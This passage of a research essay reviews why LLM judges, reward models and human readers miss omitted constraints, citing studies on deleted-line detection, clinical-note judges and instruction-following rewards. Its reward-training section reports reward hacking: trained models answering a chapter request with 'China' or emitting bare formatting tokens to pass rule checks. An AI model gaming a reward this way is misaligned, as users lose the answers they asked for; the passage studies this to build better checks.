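| A request to read carefully | Familiar answer | Some improvement |
| A statement that the wording is deliberate | Correct answer | Some improvement |

The second version is needed because any remark about wording might make the model read more closely. The results would be evidence of guessing only if the third version improved answers more than the second did. The experiment should also vary the size of the change, since a model that is guessing should revert more often after a one-letter change than after a new sentence.

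Jang and colleagues came closest to this when they told Qwen3-32B that the problems contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions as given. The best of three hints raised its accuracy on the altered maths problems from 29.6% to 42.6% in one set and from 30.6% to 40.5% in the other. Some of the failures may therefore have occurred because the model treated the altered wording as a mistake, but most failures remained. The hints also combined two messages that should be tested separately, and faulty answer keys make it unclear how high the scores could go.

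Another method lets the model report a problem instead of answering. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) used trivia questions containing a wrong word, such as one that calls the cartoon dog Snoopy a cat, and told models to reply "wrong" if they detected an error. Some versions used "mouse", which is less similar to "dog" and easier for people to notice. Reporting the error shows that the model detected it, but the instruction also prompts the model to look for errors, so it may detect more than it would in ordinary use.

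In ordinary use, a reply can show that the model detected the changed detail but assumed the user meant the familiar question, if it includes an explanation such as "You may be thinking of the version where he leaves on Sunday". Without that explanation, the user sees the same text as if the model had missed the change.

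## Whether AI judges notice what is missing

A check on the finished reply could catch an omission, whatever its cause. Developers often use an LLM judge for this check because people can't read millions of replies. The judge has to detect what the reply leaves out, and several studies suggest that language models are much worse at detecting missing content than content that is present.

### Finding deleted lines

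*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave a model a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, then asked it to list the missing lines. The documents were poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, sequences of numbers, and proposed changes to software code. The tasks were simple enough that a short program could solve every one by comparing the two versions.

They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (P), the share of the listed lines that were really missing, with recall (R), the share of the missing lines that the model listed:

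F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If ten lines of a 100-line poem are missing and the model copies out all 100 lines, its recall is 100% but its precision is 10%, so its F1 is 18%.

The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on numbers, 87.3% on poems and 30.9% on code. GPT-4o averaged 42.0%. Reasoning improved scores by about 8% in the two models tested with and without it, but added about 8,000 tokens per task, more than both versions of the average document combined.

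Models were far better at finding inserted lines than deleted ones. In poems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 mini all scored about 99.5% on finding inserted lines, but 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% respectively on finding deleted ones.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the extra lines came from Harry Potter and would stand out in a poem. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the insertions harder to spot by writing lines that suited each type of document. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still found nearly all the lines added to code, while the researchers describe the detection of missing lines as far from perfect. So the use of Harry Potter lines can't fully explain the gap.

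### Nothing to attend to

Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism is the cause. Suppose a model is checking whether line 40 of a poem appears in the second version. The model can give the line a large attention weight if it is there, but otherwise the weight goes to other lines, and the model has to infer the deletion from the lack of a good match.

To test this idea, the researchers put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average scores rose sharply:

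| Model | Gaps unmarked | Gaps marked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 52.1% |

This fits the explanation, which Fu and colleagues call an initial hypothesis, but doesn't establish it. The markers gave the model something to attend to, but they also showed how many gaps there were and where. The model then only had to copy the lines from the same places in the original, which would be easier for a person too. Telling the model how many lines were missing, but not where, would help separate the two effects.

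The high scores on numbers also show that models can detect some gaps without a marker. Many of the sequences rise or fall in equal steps, so a missing number leaves a larger step between its neighbours. A missing line of poetry may leave no such sign.

### Scores since 2025

The leaderboard on the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still had Gemini 2.5 Flash in first place in June 2026, but a rerun with a slightly newer model suggests the scores are out of date. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a format for making AI tests reproducible, reports that in this rerun Claude Sonnet 4 scored 98.6% on poems, 100% on numbers and 44.7% on code with the original prompts, an average of 81.1%.

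These scores depended heavily on how the researchers ran the test. Their first attempt often failed on long prompts and scored 71.3% across all the missing lines. They then ran the test in smaller batches, checked that no answers were missing or out of order, and repeated some batches. The score rose to 96.1% with the same model and documents.

On code, Claude Sonnet 4 listed 99.9% of the missing lines, but only 29% of the lines it listed were actually missing. An average document had fewer than four missing lines, and the model listed 13. A judge like this would catch nearly every omission but would also raise many false alarms.

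All the models in these newer tests date from 2025. Much stronger models have come out since and may well find deleted lines reliably. But even a perfect score would prove little about judges, because a judge checking a reply doesn't normally have a complete version to compare it with.

### Notes with one missing fact

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, published in August 2026 by Fox, Markham and colleagues, tests judges in that more realistic position. It concerns AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. The judge reads the transcript and looks for faults in the note.

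The researchers needed notes with exactly one known fault. They couldn't simply use clinicians' notes as the standard, because all 98 that they audited differed in some important way from the transcript. They therefore built their own pairs of notes:

1. A model listed the facts in a transcript without seeing any note, and three further checks by models looked for mistakes in the list.
2. The researchers used the list to correct the clinician's note, which gave them a clean note.
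3. They made a copy of the clean note and either removed one fact or added or altered one.
4. For removals, a panel of models from different families checked that the fact was really gone and that the note still read naturally.

Removing a fact completely was difficult because clinical notes repeat information. The panel rejected 55 of the 126 attempts. The final test had 293 pairs with an omission and 202 with added or altered content, all from simulated consultations.

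*Paired discrimination* measures how often a judge gives the flawed note a lower score than its clean twin, with ties counting as half:

D = (W + T/2) / N,

where N is the number of pairs, W the number in which the flawed note scored lower, and T the number of ties. Guessing gives 0.5. The best of the simple judges scored the note with the omission lower in 43% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 41%, so its result was 0.43 + 0.41/2, or about 0.63.

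This measure overstates how well judges do in practice, where they have no complete copy of the same note for comparison. *Single-note detection* is the share of flawed notes that a judge flags when it sees each one alone. It is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate, the share of complete notes the judge flags, because a judge that flags 40% of each is no better than chance.

Fox and colleagues tested eight simple judges, all using the same GPT-family model. The judges differed in whether they checked only that the note was true to the transcript or also that it was complete, whether they answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and whether they answered once or eight times. Paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Four of the eight show the pattern:

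| Judge | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, yes/no, once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, once | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

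The judge in the third row flagged complete notes slightly more often than incomplete ones.

### Why rewording and voting didn't help

Telling the judge to check for completeness mostly made it stricter with every note. In the first two rows of the table, the share of incomplete notes flagged rose from 9.6% to 40.3%, but false alarms also rose, from 8.9% to 31.8%. Asking for a score instead of a yes or no made the judge more lenient with every note.

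Changes like these move the judge's threshold, which is how bad a note must be before the judge flags it. If complete and incomplete notes get about the same scores, no threshold can separate them.

Voting has a similar limit. It evens out random differences between eight answers, but it can't reveal an omission that the judge rarely notices in any of them. Voting raised paired discrimination on omissions by only 0.036 on average.

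Rewording one judge's prompt helped it detect more omissions. Composo, the company where Fox and colleagues carried out the study, runs this commercial judge, described earlier, whose prompt excludes omissions. Deleting that line made no improvement, but replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection of incomplete notes to 25.6%, compared with 13.1% when the line was only deleted. False alarms stayed at 12.1%, but the reworded judge's paired discrimination was only 0.56.

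The researchers also tried GEPA, a program that has a model repeatedly rewrite a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. When they used it on the best simple judge, the resulting prompt improved paired discrimination by only 0.004 on consultations that GEPA hadn't used.

Fox and colleagues explain these failures much as Fu and colleagues explain theirs. A judge can compare a sentence about an examination that never happened with the transcript, but when a note leaves out an allergy, there is no sentence to compare. *Same verdict, different reasons* (DeLucia and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of medical chatbots, also found that AI judges did little better than chance at assessing completeness and that better prompts mainly shifted their threshold. Human reviewers may not share this weakness, since physicians in an earlier study caught planted omissions about as often as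 planted errors.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

The researchers got better results by turning the search for a gap into a series of questions about particular facts. One of their notes left out a patient's allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic, and the best simple judge passed it. Their method caught the omission in four steps:

1. **List.** A model reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists the facts that matter. An average list has 39 facts, and this one includes the allergy.
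2. **Grade.** Another model removes unsupported and repeated facts, and grades the others by how serious it would be to leave them out. The allergy is critical.
3. **Check.** The judge decides whether the note contains each fact. It marks the allergy as absent, and a further check looks again at everything marked absent.
4. **Decide.** If any critical fact is absent, the method flags the note and names the fact.

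The last step matters as much as the others because one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average of the answers. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. In a test on 47 consultations, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the incomplete notes, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same answers and the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Averaging also hid the eggs in the ten-constraint cake request.

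The rule also depends on knowing which facts are critical. When the researchers extended it to less important facts, it caught 59.0% of incomplete notes but also flagged 35.7% of complete ones, because even a good note leaves out minor details. Importance is also hard to grade. Without written instructions, two strong models agreed barely more often than chance. A physician later graded ten of the facts that had triggered the rule, without seeing the model's grades, and judged only one critical. After reconsidering them with more context, the physician judged six critical.

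A second method does the listing and checking in a single call. Its prompt came from an early run of GEPA, which had arrived at the idea of listing the facts and then checking each one. The prompt was little use at first, because the judge could write at most 1,024 tokens and had its reasoning turned off, so it had no room to follow the instructions. With up to 12,000 tokens and a high reasoning setting, it gave nearly all complete notes exactly 10 out of 10, so the researchers could flag anything lower. On the full set, the two methods compare as follows:

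| | Four steps | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the doctor receives | The missing fact | A score below 10 |

Both methods clearly outperform the simple judges but still miss most of the incomplete notes. The cheaper method catches more of them, while the more expensive one raises fewer false alarms and shows the doctor what to look for.

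Having the list explains only part of the gain. When the researchers gave a simple judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the four-step method, which listed the facts and gave a separate answer for each, reached 0.79. Evidently, a judge that has to give only one score can still fail to check the list carefully.

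Checking for listed facts can miss invented content, because a note can include false statements and still contain every fact on the list. On notes with added or altered content, the four-step method's average score reached a paired discrimination of only 0.66, lower than any of the simple judges, while the single call scored 0.98. Anyone who uses the four-step method would need a second judge to look for false statements.

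### A fact stated elsewhere

In 57 of the pairs, the researchers removed the main statement of a fact but left a second one elsewhere in the note. For example, a finding might be removed from the examination section but remain in the doctor's reasoning about the diagnosis. The four-step method caught none of these cases. The single call caught four, or 7%, about the same as its false-alarm rate.

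It is debatable whether the judges were wrong. The note still contains the fact, so a reader who goes through all of it can find it, and a method that checks whether the fact is present should count it as present. Fox and colleagues reply that the surviving statement was under a different heading in 55 of 61 such pairs, so a doctor who looks only at the usual section would miss it. The fault is then in where the information appears, and they suggest checking each section separately.

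A recipe can fail in a similar way, with worse consequences. Suppose the introduction promises an egg-free cake but the ingredients include four eggs. A judge that checks whether the reply takes account of the egg rule could pass the reply because of that promise, so the check has to cover the ingredients.

### How far the results reach

The simple judges' weak results come mainly from one model with its reasoning turned off. With reasoning set to high, one of those judges improved from 0.57 to 0.67 in paired discrimination on omissions, closing about half the gap to the 0.79 achieved by listing and checking. Reasoning also made the judges better at spotting added and altered content, so the gap between their performance on those faults and on omissions didn't close.

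A judge from the Gemini family did better on single notes. It flagged 19% to 21% of notes with an omission and 1% to 4% of complete ones when asked for one score covering accuracy and completeness. Its reasoning couldn't be turned off, so it's unclear whether the model or the reasoning explains the improvement. With this model, the four-step method caught 22.1% of incomplete notes and the simple judge caught 16.5% at the same false-alarm rate. A general question may work almost as well as the four-step method when the judge is strong enough.

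The benefit was also smaller on notes from commercial scribes. The researchers ran both methods and the best simple judge on 87 notes with a verified omission and 174 in which an earlier review had found no fault. At its original threshold, the single call flagged 85.1% of the notes with omissions but also 44.2% of the others. After the researchers reset the threshold, it flagged 32.2% and 5.2%. The simple judge flagged 29.9% and 9.8%, so the main gain was fewer false alarms. Some of those alarms may have been correct, because the earlier review could have missed omissions.

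The four-step method also resembles the way the researchers built the test, since the same model lists the facts in the transcript in both. This could have given the method an advantage, but a method that used different prompts and a different model to list the facts did about as well in paired discrimination. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the four-step method and the best simple judge disagreed, without knowing which judge had given which verdict, and sided with the four-step method every time.

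However, that physician is one of the paper's authors, and Composo sells tools for evaluating AI. The authors designed the four-step method themselves, and one of the judges they compared it with is Composo's production judge. They have released their prompts, the test notes and the judges' answers, so others can check the results.

### Asking about the eggs

"Does any ingredient contain egg?" is a better question for an AI judge than "Is anything missing from this recipe?" The judge knows what to look for and needs to check only the ingredients. To answer the broader question well, it would have to work out everything the recipe should contain or avoid, decide which of those things matter, and compare each one with the text.

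None of these studies tested judges on requests like the cake, so this is an inference from clinical notes. It probably matters less for the eggs than for some other constraints. The egg rule is a prohibition, so a recipe that breaks it contains the word "eggs", which the judge can find. A recipe without baking powder, or an agent that never sends the text message it was asked to send, leaves no such evidence. A judge asked a general question then has to notice that something is missing, so a specific question should help more.

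Breaking the general question into smaller ones isn't enough if the smaller ones are still general. Fox and colleagues tested G-Eval, a judge that scores several broad qualities separately. Its paired discrimination on omissions was 0.57, within the range of the simple judges. A rubric item such as "follows all the user's constraints" may therefore do little to catch an omitted constraint, and a specific item such as "contains no egg" would be better.

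A judge's instructions can also keep it from counting an omission as a fault. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) had two models grade replies to difficult medical questions. Claude Opus 4.6 followed a detailed protocol that covered the particular actions each reply should recommend. Gemini 3 Flash used a shorter rubric, which allowed a mild grade for a reply that refused to give the requested information but directed the user to help they could actually use. Of 551 replies that Claude marked as harmful because of what they left out, Gemini gave 477 a harm score of zero.

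Inattention is unlikely to be the main cause. Two physicians used the shorter rubric on 100 replies, and each agreed with Gemini at least about as closely as with the other physician. Gringras therefore blames the rubric and argues that a better judge using it would make the same mistake. The result shows that a judge can follow its instructions well and still pass a reply that lacks what the user asked for. Whether Claude's stricter grades were right remains uncertain, because Claude is also a model and wrote some of the replies.

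Somebody has to write the specific questions, and models are not very good at making complete lists. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models could judge whether an answer was acceptable with how well they could list all the acceptable answers. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model tested, judging scores rose from 0.60 to 0.77 and listing scores rose from 0.26 to 0.48, but the gap between them remained.

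Having another model review the list may not solve this. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* reports that missing entries were six to seven times harder to detect than other faults. A reviewer that can only remove entries will therefore tend to leave the list less complete. If the question about eggs is not on the list, the reviewer has to notice that it is missing, which is the same problem the original judge had.

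## What reward models and training do about missing constraints

When a judge overlooks a missing constraint, it accepts one faulty answer. The same error in a reward model can do more harm because developers use its scores to train other models. If a user asks for a recipe without eggs and the reward model scores a polished recipe with eggs above a plain one without them, the model being trained will write more recipes like the first.

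### How style can outweigh the egg rule

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula for fitting a reward model's scores r to recorded choices between pairs of responses. Training reduces

loss = log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)).

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. The formula doesn't refer to constraints. The reward model can learn about the egg rule only from pairs in which one response follows a similar rule and the other doesn't, and it learns how often that difference decided which response was chosen.

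Suppose people compare recipes for an egg-free cake. When two recipes differ only in polish, people choose the more polished one 88% of the time. When the recipes differ only in whether they contain eggs, people choose the one without eggs 82% of the time, because some readers don't notice the eggs. To match these choices, the gap in scores has to be ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2.0 for polish and ln(0.82 / 0.18) ≈ 1.5 for the egg rule. If the two effects simply add up, the scores are:

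| Recipe | Sound method | Polish | Egg rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, four eggs | 3.0 | +2.0 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Plain, no eggs | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The reward model now predicts that people will prefer the recipe with eggs 62% of the time. The figures are invented, and a real reward model doesn't keep separate tallies, but the example shows how a penalty can be too small even when most people in the data respected the rule. Breaking the egg rule only lowers the recipe's score when it should disqualify the recipe, as in the car wash question.

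The scores also have no natural zero. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, note that this kind of training depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every cake recipe's score wouldn't affect the training, so no particular score has to mean that a response answers the request. If all the candidates contain eggs, one of them still comes first. In practice the scores carry some information across prompts. When the researchers subtracted each prompt's average score, all six of their main reward models selected less helpful responses from a mixed pool. But the training objective doesn't guarantee this, so a developer can't count on a fixed cut-off to reject a whole batch of bad recipes.

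### Answers to the wrong request

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, tested for a bias towards polish with LLMBar, a set of 419 response pairs in which only one response follows the instruction. For the largest group of hard pairs, they matched each instruction with a similar one that asked for something different. A weak model answered the original instruction. The competing answer was written for the similar instruction, usually by a stronger model, and often reads better despite answering the wrong request.

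Two reward models and a related preference model chose correctly 64% to 70% of the time on ordinary pairs, but only 31% to 38% of the time on the 319 hard pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The best GPT-4 judge reached 82.8%, and experts agreed on 95% of a sample. The low scores are partly explained by how the researchers selected the hard pairs, which was to keep ones that misled judges based on ChatGPT. But they didn't use the reward models to select pairs, so the same attractive qualities seem to have misled those models as well.

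Newer reward models rarely make this mistake. RewardBench 2 has a similar category called Focus, in which one answer is good and three are off-topic or unresponsive. The top model overall, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, picked the good answer 98.4% of the time. It scored only 66.3% in another category, where each prompt has an added rule such as "Answer without the letter u" and only one of the four answers follows it. Some other leading reward models scored below 40% on those prompts, where random guessing would score 25%.

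These reward models can evidently detect when an answer is about the wrong thing, but they often fail to detect when it breaks one rule. A cake recipe with eggs is on the right subject and differs from a good answer in a few lines, so it is probably closer to the harder category, although eggs in a list of ingredients are easier to spot than a stray "u".

### One constraint missed

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench, which tests whether a reward model can recognise the response that obeys its instructions. In each of the test's 444 pairs, only the preferred response meets every constraint. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for an unrelated test, which measures whether language models obey rules that a program can check.

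Peng and colleagues wrote constraints on length, format, keywords, content and style into each task. GPT-4o then wrote eight responses per task, and the researchers paired one that met every constraint with one that didn't. The table shows how often four trained reward models, a reasoning model used as a judge, and the researchers' own system chose correctly.

| | Three or more missed (47 pairs) | Two missed (133 pairs) | One missed (264 pairs) |
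|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (8B) | 72.3% | 66.2% | 59.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama (8B) | 78.7% | 69.2% | 59.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma (27B) | 87.2% | 68.4% | 56.1% |
| INF-ORM (70B) | 78.7% | 69.2% | 53.8% |
| o3-mini | 81.9% | 76.3% | 64.6% |
| RewardAgent | 78.7% | 69.2% | 78.0% |

The last column applies to the cake, where a single missing constraint spoils the answer. The trained reward models did little better than guessing there, and being larger didn't help. The 70B model's 53.8% could easily be chance. GPT-4o produced the labels without human checks, so some may be wrong, and wrong labels would pull every score towards 50%.

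*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels instead. Two people checked each response against each constraint, or a program did where one was available. One response ranks above another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more, so nobody has to decide how much each constraint matters. The benchmark has 842 instructions with about seven responses each. It scores each judge by the Kendall correlation between the judge's ranking and the correct one, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

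| | Judging whole responses | Judging each constraint on a list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Best dedicated reward model | 0.13 | |
| People | | 0.76 |

The best dedicated reward model was the Skywork model that led RewardBench 2. Its correlation of 0.13 means it ordered roughly 57% of the pairs correctly.

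Differences in polish can't be the main reason for this result, because a single model wrote all the responses to a given instruction and annotators removed pairs that differed clearly in style or writing quality. In the invented example, if both recipes had been equally polished, even a small penalty for the missed constraint would have made the plain recipe win. These reward models often failed to rank the better response first even when the responses were similarly polished, so their penalty for a missed constraint must be weak or erratic.

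All the dedicated reward models in these tests are publicly available. The ones that AI companies use internally may be better.

### How much the prompt matters

A reward model might miss a constraint because its score depends mostly on the response and hardly on the request. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested this with maths problems. A small reward model chose the best of 16 solutions to each problem, which raised average accuracy from 64.4% to 66.5%. When they gave the reward model the solutions without the problem, accuracy was still 66.1%.

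However, replacing the numbers in the problem with random ones changed the scores far more than deleting the problem did, so the reward models did use the problem when it contradicted the solution. Maths solutions usually repeat the figures they need, which may be why deleting the problem had less effect. If a recipe ignores the egg rule, the reward model can find that rule only in the prompt. These reward models also predicted whether a solution was correct, not which answer people would prefer.

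*RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models more directly. It starts with several responses in different styles and pairs each with a prompt written to suit it. For example, a terse definition of armed robbery is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a workshop. Each response is right for one prompt and wrong for another, so a reward model that ignored the prompt would be right about half the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averaged 70%, which is clear evidence that it uses the prompt, but it still went against the stated preference in the other 30% of comparisons.

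### Adding checks to the reward

RewardAgent, the system in the last row of Peng and colleagues' results, adds separate checks to a reward model's score. One model decides which checks a request needs. Another extracts constraints such as word limits and writes a short program to test each one. The total is

R(x, y) = λ r(x, y) + Σ wᵢ aᵢ(x, y),

where x is the request, y the response, r the ordinary reward model's score, and each aᵢ the result of one kind of check. Peng and colleagues set λ and all the weights wᵢ to 1.

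This raised accuracy on pairs with one missed constraint from ArmoRM's 59.5% to 78.0%. When the researchers replaced the program-writing step with a single score from the same language model, accuracy on all 444 pairs fell from 75.5% to 60.4%, so adding a second model was not enough by itself.

Even with the checks added to the score, a polished answer that misses a constraint can still beat a plainer one that meets them all. RewardAgent averages the results for all the constraints it checks, so missing one out of ten lowers the average by only 0.1. With the invented scores above, the recipe with eggs would get 3.5 + 0.9 = 4.4 and the plain one 3.0 + 1.0 = 4.0. The checks would need a weight of more than 5 for the plain recipe to score higher.

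Better rewards can improve the trained model, but the evidence is mixed. Peng and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write eight responses to each of 20,000 instructions, then trained it to favour the highest-scoring response over the lowest. Its IFEval score was 52.7% when ArmoRM scored the responses and 58.2% when a version of RewardAgent built on small open models did. With responses from an existing dataset, the gain was only 0.8 points. Malik and colleagues trained one model with 17 reward models and found that results levelled off once the reward model was reasonably good. Performance fell sharply when the reward model came from a different base model, even if it ranked near the top of their benchmark.

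When a short program can't check a constraint, an LLM judge can grade the response against a rubric, and the reward is based on the criteria the response meets. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* (2025) proposes a method of this kind, and He and colleagues, who created AdvancedIF, also trained models with rubrics. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) report that training on expert-written rubrics also improved results on other tests of instruction following. However, experts are expensive, which limits how many rubrics they can write. Wen and colleagues' results support the general idea, since every model they tested with and without a list of constraints ranked responses better with the list.

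### Obeying the rule and dropping the question

A developer can also leave out the reward model and reward responses only for following rules that a program can check, so neither polish nor answering the question raises the score. For each prompt, the language model writes several responses, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way on IFTrain, the training set that accompanies Pyatkin's IFBench. After 180 steps, the reward had reached its maximum, and the median answer had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, it was 18 words. When given a prompt to write a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911–12 revolution without using any word more than four times, the trained model answered "China" and received full marks.

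The score on Pyatkin's IFBench rose from 27% to 43% over the first 180 steps, but the score on AdvancedIF, which also grades content, fell from 39.2% to 37.4%.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in five setups with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After training on checkable rules, the models obeyed the rules on 45% of prompts, up from 27%, but the average quality of their answers, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. When asked to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points, one trained model wrote "!?!?" before each of the four words and defined none of them.

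The reward caused these omission failures. The user's question is the defining constraint, but the program rewarded only the unusual bullet points, which are a detail.

Larger models can fail in the same way. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one question was rated 9.3 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but was rated 2 for quality. Among the leading models that Yoon and colleagues compared, those that scored higher on obeying rules tended to give worse answers. This comparison alone can't show that training on rules was the cause, because the models differ in many other ways. The open OLMo 3 models are better evidence, since their developers released versions from before and after a stage of training that included rewards for obeying rules. In all three pairs, the later version obeyed more rules and gave worse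 answers.

### Two ways to keep the question in the reward

Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. If x is the question, c the added rule and y the response, then

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) × p(y | x).

The first factor is the chance that the response obeys the rule, which the program checks. The second factor, which the program's reward leaves out, is how likely the response would be as an answer to the question alone.

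Their remedy, CALIF, puts a version of the second factor back. Before training, the original model answers each prompt once with the rule and once without it. The researchers then measure how probable each answer is given the question alone, using the average log-probability per token. These two values mark out a normal range. A response that earns something from the program gets a bonus of 0.1 if it falls within the range, no bonus if it falls below, and no reward at all if it falls above. With an invented range of −1.5 to −1.0, the rewards would be:

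| Response | Average log-probability | Obeys the rule | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bare word | −5.0 | yes | 1.0 |
| Full answer | −1.2 | yes | 1.1 |
| One phrase repeated many times | −0.6 | yes | 0 |
| Full answer | −1.2 | no | 0 |

The upper limit is there because repetitive text is very predictable. When the researchers simply rewarded probability, Qwen3-1.7B's average response grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, much of it repetition, and its quality fell from 4.0 to 1.9.

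With CALIF, answers across the five setups followed the rules on 35% of prompts, up from 27%, and quality stayed at 4.6. That is less than half the gain from the program's reward alone, but many of the extra passes under that reward came from answers that had become much worse. A standard penalty for drifting from the original model was less effective. In Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty strong enough to preserve quality left almost no gain in rule-following. Using an LLM judge to award the bonus also worked, but every response needs an extra grading step. Quality was somewhat higher in most comparisons, and rule-following was slightly lower.

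CALIF still gives a higher reward to a bare word that obeys the rule than to a full answer that breaks it. It also wouldn't enforce the egg rule. Suppose the rule is part of the question, and listing eggs lowers the total log-probability of a 300-token recipe by 3. The per-token average falls by only 0.01, so the recipe would almost certainly stay in the normal range. The method can detect a response that no longer addresses the question, but a single wrong ingredient changes the average too little to be detected.

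Goldstein and colleagues address this by including content in the rubric. Each task in their training set, LIFT-Train, asks for a document on a given topic and combines checkable rules with criteria for what the text must cover, which an LLM judge grades. Throughout training on this set, the same Qwen model wrote answers with a median length of about 390 to 530 words. Training on a version without section outlines, whose prompts look more like IFTrain's, also avoided the collapse. The topics still differed from IFTrain's, so the comparison is imperfect, but it supports the view that the content criteria prevented the collapse. Gains on outside tests were small, at 0.9 points on AdvancedIF and 0.3 on ComplexBench.

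They state that a response which meets only the formatting rules earns close to nothing, but their formula is less strict. It gives 10% of the reward for following the outline and 90% for the average score on all other criteria, which include letter case and word counts as well as content. If half of those criteria concern content, a response could fail every content criterion and still earn about half the reward.

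### Making the defining constraint decisive

Averaging is as much a problem in a reward as in a test score. If the egg rule is one of ten criteria in a rubric, an answer that breaks it loses only a tenth of the reward.

Rewarding only perfect responses removes that problem but can leave the model with little to learn from. If the model meets each of ten criteria 70% of the time, independently of the others, only 2.8% of its responses are perfect. About 80% of groups of eight responses would contain no perfect one, so all eight would get zero reward and training would not favour any of them.

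The scoring rule suggested earlier for tests could also serve as a reward:

reward = d × (share of the other criteria met),

where d is 1 if the response meets every defining constraint and 0 otherwise. Answering the question has to be one of the defining constraints, or a one-word reply could still earn full marks. Neither LIFT-Train nor CALIF works this way, so the effect on training is untested.

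The multiplication relies on the share never being negative. A reward model's scores can be negative, and their zero point is arbitrary, so zero might be a good score. To combine the two, a developer would have to rank every recipe with eggs below every recipe without them.

The reward also depends on an accurate check. Goldstein and colleagues compared their judge with human graders on 305 judgments about content. The judge accepted 97% of the passages people accepted, but also 45 of the 78 people rejected. When given the whole document instead of the relevant part, it accepted 68 of the 78. If a judge that lenient decided d, a recipe with eggs would still earn the reward more than half the time.

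The egg rule is probably easier to judge than most content criteria, but during training the model will learn to exploit any gap in the check. A program that only searches for the word "egg" would reject a good recipe titled "Egg-free sponge" and accept a chocolate cake made with mayonnaise, which normally contains eggs.

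## Whether human readers notice what is missing

People are often the last check on an AI reply, and reward models learn from their choices between replies. If readers overlook missing content more than other faults, a host who asked for an egg-free cake recipe may bake one with eggs, and reward models may learn to rate such recipes highly. Psychologists studied how people handle missing information long before chatbots existed, and their results give some reason to worry.

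### Learning and searching

Around 1970, Jenkins and Sainsbury trained pigeons to peck at a lighted key for food. For one group, a black dot appeared only on trials when pecking earned food; for the other, only on trials when pecking earned nothing. The dot was equally informative in both cases, but the pigeons learned clearly better when its presence meant food than when its absence did. Newman, Wolff and Hearst reported this *feature-positive effect* in adult humans in 1980.

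People searching a display also notice a feature more easily when it is present than when it is missing. They find a circle with a line through it just as quickly among many plain circles as among few. Finding a plain circle among circles with lines takes longer with each circle added, apparently because people have to check them one by one. Looking for eggs in a recipe resembles the easy search, while noticing that it has no baking powder resembles the hard one. Readers can still notice the omission, but it takes more effort, and a hurried reader may give up too early.

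These experiments used dots and circles, and the people searching knew what they were looking for. A reader of an AI reply may not know that anything is missing.

### Judging a product from a short description

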